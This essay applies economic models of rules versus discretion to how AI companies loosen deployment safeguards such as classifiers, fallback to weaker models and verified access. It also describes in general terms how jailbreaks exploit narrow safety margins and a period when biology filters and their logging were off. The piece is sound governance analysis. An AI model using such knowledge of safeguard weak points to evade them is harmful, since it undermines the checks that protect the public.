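# Rules and staff discretion in loosening AI deployment safeguards

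## What deployment safeguards are and what counts as loosening them

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards to stop or restrict harmful use of deployed models, meaning those already available to customers. For example, a chatbot that explains how vaccines work may refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and a coding assistant that repairs software may refuse to break into it. Most safeguards run on the company's own computers, so staff can change them after release without recalling anything. They do so fairly often, in many cases because users have complained.

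Some of these changes make a safeguard more accurate, and others make it weaker. The worry is that a company with good reasons for strict safeguards at launch will gradually lose them through small concessions, each made in response to a pressing complaint. Economists who study central banks call a related problem time inconsistency, in which the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Some of them proposed binding rules as the remedy. Whether such rules suit AI companies depends partly on what exactly their staff are changing.

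### How a company restricts a deployed model

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers form another layer around the model. They are smaller automated systems that check the user's request and the model's answer and flag what looks harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents both as layers of a "defense in depth," in which no single layer is perfect but an attacker has to get through several.

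When a classifier flags a request, the company can block the answer or send the request to a weaker model, which is called fallback. Anthropic chose fallback for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. At launch, its classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Fallback is meant to reduce what the model can do. Anthropic found that the safeguarded Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers catch the requests and Opus 4.8 answers them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leaves more to the user. It holds a suspicious request while a further automated check runs, and the user can sometimes choose to retry on a faster,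 less capable model instead of waiting.

Other safeguards apply to the customer. If an OpenAI account sends many risky-looking requests about hacking or biology, the extra checks may run for a time on everything it sends. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company temporarily revokes access past certain thresholds, either for the user or for the whole organisation if it has not given each user a separate identifier. Customers can appeal. An account ban revokes access permanently.

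Companies can also relax safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have verified. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit of a published software flaw, which a defender might want in order to test a repair. For an ordinary user, the system flags the request or the model offers a harmless substitute such as a version scanner. For a vetted defender, the model writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live target. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which requires stronger verification, will do that. The effect of a clearance also varies by model. One lower clearance can reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra in some workspaces, but its holders still get standard safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models.

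Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests, so companies also analyse stored conversations. Under an October 2024 plan still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. With Fable 5, the company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

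Unlike a safeguard, a usage limit caps how much a customer may use a service, mainly to ration computing power. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, Anthropic let most subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then moved it to paid credits. At launch, the company had offered to extend an earlier free period "if capacity allows", referring to computing capacity. Usage limits and safeguards can feel similar to a customer who has just hit one, but a company that relaxes a usage limit bears most of the cost itself and sees it immediately, whereas the harm from relaxing a safeguard comes later and falls mostly on outsiders.

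### Three levels of change

At the lowest level, staff, typically those who run the system, change an operating setting, such as the score above which a classifier flags content or the examples used to train it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's "constitution" (the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content), took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic did not say who gave the final approval.

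A product policy settles the broader questions of which subjects the classifiers cover, whether a flagged user gets a refusal or a fallback, and who qualifies for verified access. Senior management typically decides these. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and then, according to OpenAI, advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Governments sometimes take part too. In June 2026, after federal approval, Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations.

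The top level is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test for and handle severe risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework matched levels of capability to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Changing a framework takes more people than changing a lower-level safeguard. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that selects some of the company's directors. Anthropic also publishes the new text and logs the differences. OpenAI has two documents at this level: the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation,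 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practice to laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI expects to keep revising both.

The levels are only loosely connected. Staff can relax the thresholds under a framework without changing its wording. Anthropic's policy partly covers this gap. When the company describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, a public assessment due every three to six months, it commits to either follow that description or "track and report noteworthy changes". The policy adds that the company should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. The public may therefore learn that a threshold has moved months after the change. A company can also rewrite its framework so that a promise binds it less, while leaving every filter as it was. This counts as loosening too, even though it wouldn't show up in the number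 of blocked requests.

### Rules, discretion and the ground between them

A rule fixes in advance the condition under which a setting may change. Discretion is authority to change the setting case by case, without such a condition. For example, a rule might allow staff to relax a threshold only after the classifier has missed fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a fixed test for thirty consecutive days. Under full discretion, staff could relax it whenever they found complaints about it convincing. Most real provisions fall somewhere between the two.

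Phrases such as "where appropriate" are hard to classify as either rules or grants of discretion. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate". This is worded like a rule but doesn't state when an evaluation is required. Nobody outside the company could show that Anthropic had broken it, because if a year passed without an outside evaluation, it could be that none was appropriate. In practice the phrase gives staff discretion, except perhaps that they may have to explain to a colleague why they skipped an evaluation, which can matter inside an organisation.

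Another provision in the same policy also relies on judgement but is stricter. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". On a natural reading, a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks it is, so the executives who might find a review inconvenient cannot avoid one on their own.

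An automated safeguard can work like a rule for customers while the company remains free to change it. OpenAI's suspension system acts on defined thresholds, but OpenAI describes these systems as "still being calibrated" and states no condition for moving the thresholds.

### Loosening and recalibration

A classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). With any given classifier, staff can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. To reduce both, engineers need a classifier that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Anthropic deliberately leans towards strictness by blocking a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

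An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose that users send one million requests about biology, of which 100 are harmful.

| Invented case | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, original threshold | 20% (about 200,000) | 1 of 100 |
| Retrained classifier | 3% (about 30,000) | 1 of 100 |
| Old classifier, less strict threshold | 3% (about 30,000) | 10 of 100 |

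Retraining the classifier here is a recalibration, a change that cuts false positives without letting more harmful requests through, whereas moving the old classifier's threshold is a loosening. Either change would block about 170,000 fewer requests, so users couldn't tell which one the company had made from their own experience or from an announcement that gave only the fall in blocked requests. Anthropic's August 2026 post on Fable 5 reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks and says the retrained classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate. This evidence is consistent with a recalibration but doesn't establish one.

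Loosening a safeguard is not necessarily a mistake. Nine more misses might be a fair trade for 170,000 answered questions if the misses were minor, and a terrible one if each could help somebody build a weapon.

Two problems make it harder to tell loosening from recalibration in practice. The first is jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Many of them get an attacker only slightly past the classifier's boundary, where requests are still harmless if the safety margin is wide. Narrowing the margin might therefore make an attacker's work easier without causing extra misses in ordinary traffic, so staff who want to call a change a recalibration need to test it against people who are trying to defeat the safeguard. The second problem is how false positives are counted. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 yet reported fewer false positives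 than Fable 5 had at launch. It defined false positives there as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", so the count may leave out harmless requests inside the margin, which the classifier is meant to block.

### Why one kind of error is easier to see

Users know immediately when a filter blocks a harmless request, and they have good reason to complain. OpenAI provides a thumbs-down button and a support channel for such complaints, and Anthropic asks users for feedback. Complaints can bring quick changes. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic had reversed a policy.

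Nobody has the same motive to report a false negative. The user who got the harmful answer wanted it, and a victim may never learn that a model was involved. False negatives are also hard to find by random sampling. With the less strict threshold in the invented example, the system answers roughly 970,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. An auditor who read 10,000 of those requests at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the harmful ones.

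Companies do search for misses, using hired attackers, bug bounties and log analysis. The results tend to reach the public slowly. The misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) published in September 2026 go back to December 2025, although the company may have acted on them much sooner. Searching also requires records, and these can be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, drawing on the company's own Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of flags. Anthropic later had a model reread everything these people had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly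 all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. No complaint prompted this gap, so it is not an example of staff giving way to users. It does show how long a complete failure can last when it inconveniences nobody, since a fault that blocked every harmless request on the same platforms would hardly have lasted a day.

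Misses sometimes surface quickly and create pressure to tighten a safeguard. Within days of the Fable 5 launch, Amazon researchers' report of a bypass had reached the US government, and Anthropic responded with a stricter classifier that also blocks more harmless requests. Still, staff who adjust a safeguard at their discretion hear about false positives all the time and about false negatives only occasionally. This is a reason to expect drift toward looser safeguards, but it doesn't show that such drift happens.

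The evidence has to show whether discretion produces a cumulative drift that the company would have rejected if asked in advance. Recalibrations do not count towards such a drift, however many there are, and a single loosening does not amount to one. The benchmark is what the company thought wise before the complaints came in. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it meant to reduce false positives, so some later relaxation was part of the original plan. Erosion would begin where the relaxation went further than Anthropic would have accepted on 9 June. The launch announcement did not specify that point, so outsiders have to infer it.

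## Why a sincere promise of strict safeguards may not be kept

A company might relax a safeguard further than it would have accepted at launch even if its staff are careful and its promise was sincere. Economists have an explanation for this. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government whose goals everyone shares and which knows exactly what its actions will do. They showed that if this government picks the best available action at every moment, the results are generally worse than if it had followed a suitable rule. The paper was one of two joint articles that won them the economics Nobel Prize in 2004.

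"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives a flood plain as its simplest example. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If the government would really refuse to build dams, sensible people would live elsewhere and no dams would be needed. But people can see that it won't refuse, so they build houses, and army engineers then build the dams. Announcing that there will be no dams changes nothing, even if the minister is sincere, whereas a law against building on the plain would work.

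Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. But people who expected that policy would not bother inventing, so governments set the length of a patent in advance and stick to it.

In both examples, people base a decision now on what they expect the government to do later. When the time comes, officials treat those earlier decisions as fixed, so they ignore how their own predictable choice influenced what people decided. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version of the argument, choosing case by case is as good as planning ahead only if the later policy doesn't affect anyone's earlier decision, or if that effect doesn't change welfare. This condition largely determines whether the theory applies to AI safeguards.

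### Laxity with and without a binding rule

Barro and Gordon (1983) turned the argument into a small model of inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. A central bank gets some benefit from creating more inflation than people expected, such as lower unemployment or a lighter public debt. They estimated that one extra percentage point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of the US government's debt by about $10 billion. Inflation also does harm, whether or not people expected it.

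The same model can describe safeguards. Let x be the laxity of a safeguard, where zero stands for the strictness that would be best overall (which need not mean blocking everything). Let e be the laxity that outsiders expect when they make their own plans. The loss in each period is

L = (a/2)x² − b(x − e).

The first term is harm, which grows faster and faster as the safeguard loosens. The second is the gain from being laxer than outsiders expected, where b is the value of one unit of surprise. Barro and Gordon gave their policymaker the preferences of a typical member of the public, so selfishness does not cause the problem that follows.

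Under discretion, staff choose x after outsiders have formed their expectation, e. Each small increase in laxity adds harm at the rate ax and gain at the rate b, so staff loosen until ax = b, which gives x = b/a whatever e is. Outsiders can work this out, so they expect b/a from the start. The surprise is then zero and brings no gain, and the loss is (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/(2a).

With a binding rule, outsiders expect exactly what the rule prescribes, so the second term disappears. The loss is then (a/2)x², and the best rule is x = 0.

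Suppose a = 2 and b = 4. The last two rows of the table concern reputation, and d measures how much the company cares about the next period.

| Situation | Expected laxity | Actual laxity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Binding rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breach of a promise that outsiders believed | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Strictness that nobody expected | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Reputation only, d = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
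| Reputation only, d = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The loss is 4 under discretion and zero under the rule, although the same people with the same aims are in charge in both cases. The unnecessary laxity of 2 is a leniency bias, the gap between the strictness a decision-maker chooses and the strictness that would be best overall. Economists call the equivalent gap in monetary policy the inflation bias.

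An executive can promise zero laxity at launch and fully intend to keep that promise. If outsiders believe it, the executive later finds that loosening to 2 would turn a loss of 0 into a real gain of 4. Outsiders who foresee this don't believe the promise. An executive who keeps it anyway loses 8, twice as much as by loosening. A company in that position might operate under regulations written for lax companies while paying for strict filters.

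### Reputation as a substitute for a rule

A company that releases one model after another needs people to believe its promises each time. Barro and Gordon asked whether a policymaker's fear of losing that kind of trust could replace a binding rule. In their analysis, outsiders trust the current promise if the policymaker kept the last one. After a breach, they expect discretionary behaviour for one period and then trust the policymaker again. The policymaker multiplies the next period's losses by a factor d between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the policymaker is patient.

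Suppose that a company has promised some laxity x. By breaking the promise it can move to b/a while outsiders still expect x, which gains it (a/2)(b/a − x)². In the next period it suffers the loss from discretion in place of the smaller loss it had promised. Seen from today, this costs d(a/2)[(b/a)² − x²]. The company keeps its word if the cost is at least as large as the gain. At x = 0 the gain is b²/2a and the cost is only d times as much, so a promise of zero laxity fails for every d below 1. The strictest promise that holds is the one for which gain and cost are equal. Dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − x) leaves b/a − x = d(b/a + x), and therefore

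x = (b/a)(1 − d)/(1 + d).

With a = 2, b = 4 and d = 0.5, the lowest sustainable laxity is 0.67. At that level, the company would gain 1.78 today from a breach and lose the same amount through reduced trust. With d = 0.9, the lowest sustainable laxity falls to 0.11. Reputation removes about two-thirds of the leniency bias when the company is impatient (d = 0.5) and about 95% when it is patient (d = 0.9).

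The result that perfect strictness always fails depends on the particular loss function and on how quickly outsiders forgive. If they withheld trust for two periods, a company with d = 0.9 would lose 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times what it gained by breaking its promise, so it would keep a promise of perfect strictness. Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to work out how long people would stay distrustful. They also saw a drawback in long punishments, because when results depend partly on luck, people will sometimes punish a policymaker who did nothing wrong. The same could happen to an AI company, since a clever jailbreak of a strict safeguard can look much like a lax safeguard to outsiders.

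Reputation also works badly when outsiders are slow to notice a breach. A "period" in the model is roughly how long the policymaker can benefit from a breach before anyone reacts. Suppose a company discounts the future by 2% a month. If outsiders notice a looser threshold within a month, d is 0.98 and the lowest sustainable laxity in the example is 0.02. If they take six months to notice, d is about 0.89 and the lowest sustainable laxity rises to 0.12. Anthropic's Risk Reports come out three to six months apart, so a quiet change of threshold would be closer to the second case unless users or outside testers spotted it first.

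Reputation can be weaker still if the company's dealings with outsiders will end. If everyone knows which period is the last, nobody can punish a breach in it, so the company will break its promise then. Outsiders will therefore distrust it in the last period whatever it does in the one before, which leaves it no reason to keep its promise in that period either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no promise holds. An uncertain ending only lowers the discount factor d. Barro and Gordon also expected d to be low in wartime, and inflation therefore high. An AI company convinced that the next year will decide its race with rivals might similarly give little weight to the years after it.

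A good rule can call for different levels of strictness at different times. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that force one course of action in all circumstances from rules that set out different responses in advance. Barro and Gordon worked out the best rule of the second kind for a case in which b changes after outsiders have formed their expectations. If b is 4 on average, the rule sets laxity at (b − 4)/2, which is 1 when b rises to 6 and −1 when it falls to 2. The policymaker has to be stricter than usual in calm times, even though this does some harm, so that outsiders continue to expect zero laxity on average. During an epidemic, for example, a company might relax its biology filters for vaccine researchers. If it relaxed them in every emergency and never tightened them afterwards, it would be breaking this rule, and outsiders would learn to expect more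 laxity. Barro and Gordon's rule depends on somebody being able to write down the right response beforehand, and other models support discretion for situations where nobody can do that.

### Who relies on a promise about AI safeguards

Time inconsistency can explain a loosening of AI safeguards only if some outsiders act on the company's promise before the company decides whether to keep it, and the company gains by being laxer than they expected. These conditions are more plausible for some outsiders than for others.

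Of the outsiders who rely on a company's promise, regulators come closest to fitting Barro and Gordon's account. They often decide before a launch how closely to supervise a model or whether to allow it at all, and a regulator who expects strict safeguards may ask for little else. After the regulator decides, the company can please its users with looser filters until the regulator notices. A regulator who foresaw this would impose heavier conditions at the start, and the company would bear them even if it meant to keep its safeguards strict. But regulators can also punish a breach severely, so a company should have more reason to protect its reputation with them than with most outsiders, provided they find out about breaches.

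Business customers differ in how strict they want safeguards to be. A firm that sells homework software to schools might choose a model for its strict safeguards and spend months building on it. The AI company could then loosen those safeguards to attract other users, knowing that the firm would find it expensive to leave. A firm that tests computer security has the opposite worry, since its product may stop working if the safeguards become stricter than it expected. An AI company with many customers like the security firm benefits from being laxer than people expected, and it also has to protect its reputation for permissiveness. Separate settings for different customers, including verified access, would ease the conflict.

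If rivals keep their safeguards strict because they expect others to do the same, the first company to loosen could win customers. The advantage probably wouldn't last, since rivals can quickly test one another's public models and respond. Or each company might want to loosen its safeguards no matter what it expects the others to do. That would be an ordinary race, and one company couldn't end it by binding only itself.

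The general public relies on these promises least directly, since few people change their plans after reading a safety framework. A hospital might conceivably spend less on computer security because it trusted AI companies to refuse help to hackers, and loosening the safeguards would then hurt it more. But the AI company would gain nothing from the hospital's mistake. In the model, this kind of reliance increases the harm from laxity without changing b, so it gives a conscientious company another reason to keep its promise.

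The company also gains from loosening safeguards when everyone expects it, because users are pleased to get an answer instead of a refusal. If we add this benefit to the model as cx, staff with discretion choose x = (b + c)/a, and the best binding rule is x = c/a. The difference is still b/a, so only the part of the gain that depends on surprise creates time inconsistency. For most complaints about refusals, that part may well be small.

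If nobody relied on the promise, b is zero. With a = 2 and c = 4, staff who start with zero laxity will then drift to 2. They will be right to do so because the original setting was too strict, and a binding promise of zero laxity would prevent them from correcting it.

That conclusion assumes that the company counts all the harm. Suppose that a = 2 reflects only the harm that the company itself suffers, and that a would be 8 if it included everyone else's. The company still chooses a laxity of 2, but the best laxity overall is 0.5. This is also a leniency bias, but the company would have chosen 2 on launch day too, so helping it keep its own resolutions doesn't correct the bias. Someone has to make the company pay for the harm to outsiders or take over the decision.

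### Present bias and the reward for complaining

Kydland and Prescott stressed that their result is "not due to myopia", since their policymakers consider the entire future and still choose badly. Safeguards can also weaken because of short-sightedness. One form of it is present bias, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones, so that a person's ranking of two options changes as one of them comes close. Kydland and Prescott distinguished their problem from an older one of this type, in which successive generations have different preferences and each would like to revise the previous one's plan.

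Suppose that refusing a customer's demand costs a company 6 in immediate complaints, while granting it causes expected harm of 10 three months later. The staff give half weight to anything that isn't immediate. At launch, both costs are in the future and count as 3 and 5, so the staff plan to refuse. When the customer makes the demand, the complaints count as 6 and the later harm still counts as 5, so they give in. This reversal doesn't depend on what anyone outside the company believed. A rule that delays every loosening by a week would restore the original decision, because giving in would bring no immediate relief. Discounting at a constant rate does not cause such reversals, because the relative weight of the two costs stays the same as they get closer. Staff who answer for this week's complaints but not for next year's misuse may behave as though they had present bias, even if each of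 them is patient in private life.

Another mechanism starts with the people who complain. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, which the state never shut down however much money they lost. He called this a soft budget constraint. In an appreciation published in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland writes that these firms hardly responded to prices and demanded more and more, which caused general shortage.

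Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modeled the idea formally in 1995, with a perfectly rational rescuer. Suppose a lender puts 10 into a project without knowing its quality. A bad project needs another 10 and then returns 15. The lender would not have funded the project knowing it would take 20 to get back 15, but once the first 10 is gone, it is worth spending another 10 to get 15. Borrowers who enjoy running projects foresee the rescue and bring in bad ones. The remedy is to make rescue less attractive. In the model, splitting credit among smaller lenders can do this, because a lender who must share the returns with a newcomer has less reason to make the rescue work.

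An AI company can end up in the lender's position when a customer builds a product around requests that the safeguards block, then complains that the business will fail without an exemption. By then, the company would rather grant the exemption than lose the customer. Other customers see this and learn to complain instead of rewording their requests or applying for verified access. The case closely resembles the flood plain example, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares the lender's problem with other dynamic commitment problems in economics. However, the company gains by rescuing customers who correctly expected it to, whereas the policymaker in Barro and Gordon's model gains by surprising people who trusted it.

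Any of these mechanisms could lead to loosened thresholds, but other evidence can help distinguish them. If the cause is a soft budget constraint, complaints should increase after each concession and come more often from customers who could have adapted. This pattern might appear in OpenAI's resets of usage limits for its coding agent Codex. If the cause is present bias, concessions should cluster when complaints are loudest, and a short delay should prevent many of them. A delay would do little against a soft budget constraint, because the concession would still look worthwhile a week later. Identifying time inconsistency in the strict sense requires evidence that somebody relied on the promise. Customers may also complain because the classifier is bad, in which case recalibrating it is the proper response.

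### Whether staff can simply decline the temptation

Some economists doubted that central banks needed rules to escape the inflation bias. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that a bank that cannot bind itself can still avoid the bias. McCallum (1996), in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, explains that central bankers would like less unemployment than the economy can sustain, but thoughtful ones realise that they cannot systematically fool the public and stop trying, though they still respond to shocks. In the model of safeguards, staff who reasoned this way would treat the surprise x − e as beyond their control and minimise the harm alone, which gives zero laxity without a binding rule.

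Surprising people doesn't work on average, but on a day when outsiders trust the company, loosening still brings a gain of 4 in the numerical example. Keeping the promise means giving up that gain. Barro and Gordon's formula suggests that people who care enough about the following periods could do so. Kydland and Prescott had traced the problem to future policymakers, who don't have to consider how their choices affect people's decisions today. A thoughtful head of safety can resist the temptation only while he or she holds the job.

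McCallum's argument also applies poorly to the gains that don't depend on surprise. Central bankers can learn from experience that surprise inflation doesn't achieve what they want. But when staff loosen a filter, complaints fall and stay down even after everyone has come to expect the looser filter, so staff have no failure to learn from, at least until the harm appears.

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, held in 1998 that central banks don't aim for unemployment below its natural rate, the level consistent with no inflation surprises (reported in Ruge-Murcia, 2001, *The Inflation Bias When the Central Bank Targets the Natural Rate of Unemployment*). Without that aim, they aren't tempted to create surprise inflation. The equivalent for an AI company would be staff who aim for the right level of strictness and have no wish to be laxer than people expect.

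Even then, Cukierman and Gerlach show in *The Inflation Bias Revisited*, a bias can return if the bank is uncertain about the economy and dislikes too little employment more than too much. The bank then leans towards inflation as insurance against a slump. In Ruge-Murcia's version the bias is (λφ/γ)(exp(γ²σ²/2) − 1), where λ is the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment, φ is the weight on unemployment, γ is the degree of asymmetry and σ² is the variance of unemployment given what the bank knows. With λ, φ and γ all equal to 1, the bias is 0.28 when the variance is 0.5 and 0.65 when it is 1. Ruge-Murcia found evidence of this asymmetry in American and French data, but not in British, Canadian or Italian data.

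This reply seems to fit AI companies, because staff hear about blocked harmless requests much more often than about missed harmful ones. Staff who are unsure about next month's traffic might set a threshold a little loose to avoid complaints. But if γ is negative, the bias is towards strictness, and the wide safety margin at Fable 5's launch suggests that Anthropic then feared misses more. That might reverse as complaints accumulate and no disaster happens. In central banking, the public anticipates the extra inflation that the bank allows as insurance, so on average it does not raise employment. A looser threshold, by contrast, does block fewer harmless requests, and it is a bias only if the staff's fear of complaints is out of proportion to the actual harms.

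Commitment might help even an institution that isn't tempted to overreach. In *The science of monetary policy*, Clarida, Galí and Gertler (1997) found that a central bank might gain from it even when the bank isn't trying to push output too high. In the models they use, inflation today depends partly on expected inflation tomorrow, so a promise to be tough later helps immediately. Once the promise has helped, the bank no longer has a reason to keep it. A company might similarly calm regulators after a serious misuse case by promising a year of stricter filters. Six months later, with the regulators calm, keeping the filters would bring the company mostly complaints.

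Central banks did get inflation down, but this does not settle who was right. Walsh (2002), in *Commentary*, notes that economists at most major central banks believed they had conquered the inflation bias. Walsh is less certain whether they did so by simply doing the right thing, aiming only for what was attainable, or earning a reputation through openness. Some officials wanted help resisting the temptation to inflate. Blinder (2019), in the lecture *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn’t*, quotes Paul Volcker, who led the Federal Reserve from 1979, as writing that its money growth targets left it "lashed to the mast". Blinder calls this an unusual commitment device.

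McCallum's second objection was to the remedies. If the lack of any absolute way to commit really is a problem, a contract between a government and its central bank only moves the problem to the government, which has the same reasons to let inflation rise and can decline to enforce the contract. The same applies to an AI company whose board must approve any weakening of its safety framework. If the directors feel the same pressure from customers and rivals as the executives do, they can sincerely intend to refuse and then approve the change.

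## When discretion is better than a fixed rule

A fixed rule can refer only to things that its writers foresaw and that somebody can check later. Staff who run a safeguard learn about problems beyond these. They may find that a new jailbreak gets past a classifier, or that a filter meant for weapons research is blocking doctors. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats. Two months later, Anthropic expected its retrained biology classifier to interrupt far fewer questions about lab results and symptoms. A rule that froze the classifiers on launch day would have prevented both changes.

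How much freedom this justifies depends on who else can see what the staff see. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) asked the same question about central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*. If a bank has no private information, society can work out the best policy as well as the bank can and put it in a rule. In that case, Kehoe says in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, "we, society, can just tell the Fed" what to do. The three economists treat opt-outs for rare and exotic events separately, because they think everyone agrees those are needed.

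The same reasoning applies to a classifier. If only its miss rate on a fixed test mattered, a rule could specify an acceptable rate, and staff judgement would add nothing. Discretion is useful when staff know something the rule's authors can't verify, for example that a surge of flagged questions about toxins comes from nursing students before an exam.

### A floor under staff discretion

Economists study this trade-off as a delegation problem. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977. A principal lets a better-informed but biased agent decide, and can restrict the agent's choices. Here the principal is a company's board and the agent is its safeguards staff.

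Let t be the right strictness for a safeguard, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The scale covers reasonable settings, so the safeguard stays on even at 0. Staff observe t and the board does not. Staff prefer t − k, where k is their leniency bias, perhaps because they are the ones who hear the complaints. If the actual setting is s, the loss is (s − t)².

The best fixed rule is 0.5, which loses 1/12, or 0.083, on average. Full discretion loses k² every time. The board can also let staff choose any setting at or above a floor f. They then pick t − k if that is above the floor and the floor itself if it isn't, so the floor binds whenever t is below f + k. The average loss is

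(f³ + k³)/3 + (1 − f − k)k².

This is smallest at f = k, where it equals k² − (4/3)k³.

| Arrangement | Loss if k = 0.2 | Loss if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Discretion above a floor at k | 0.029 | 0.075 |

Full discretion beats the fixed rule as long as k is below about 0.29. The floor beats both. With k = 0.2, the floor binds when the right strictness, t, is below 0.4. In those cases t averages 0.2, which is the level of the floor, and the average loss is k²/3 instead of the k² under full discretion. When t is above 0.4, the company accepts an error of 0.2 in return for using what the staff know. Staff can also tighten the safeguard as far as they like after a new attack without asking anyone. With k = 0.4, the floor binds 80% of the time, but the remaining discretion is still worth having. At k = 0.5, the best floor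 becomes the fixed rule.

The floor sometimes rules out a setting that both the board and the staff want. If t is 0.05, for example, both would prefer a setting laxer than 0.2. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) describes the same effect for a cap and explains that the agent would make the extreme choice too often if the principal allowed it. Such a floor could keep doctors from getting an answer even when everyone who knows the facts thinks they should get one.

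The board would not do better by asking staff to report t and setting the safeguard itself, because staff would learn to report a lower number. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) proves that a ceiling is the best rule in the mirror-image case, where an expert leans upwards. Any rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile in effect gives the expert a menu from which to pick the option closest to his or her own ideal, and no menu does better than a single limit.

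Staff may also have to work to find out t. A safety team that can't change any settings has little reason to spend a week reading logs. Ball and Gao show that when information takes effort to get, the principal may do best to forbid the choice an uninformed agent would make, to make staying ignorant unattractive. They also find that a slightly biased agent can be better than an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by punishing ignorance.

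### When nobody knows the size of the bias

A board will rarely know the bias, k. If it sets a floor of 0.2 and the bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly more than under the fixed rule. If it sets a floor of 0.4 and the bias is 0.2, the loss is 0.040, the same as under full discretion. If the two biases are equally likely, the best single floor is about 0.32, with an average loss of 0.055. The average loss would be 0.083 under the fixed rule and 0.100 under full discretion, so a floor is still worth having when the board can only guess at k.

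A board that cares most about the worst case should set the floor for the largest bias it thinks possible. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion even when the principal doesn't know how likely each value of t is and draws the limits partly at random. A board could also offer staff several sets of terms and infer their bias from the set they pick. However, *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that one limit for everybody is best when the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors do disproportionate harm.

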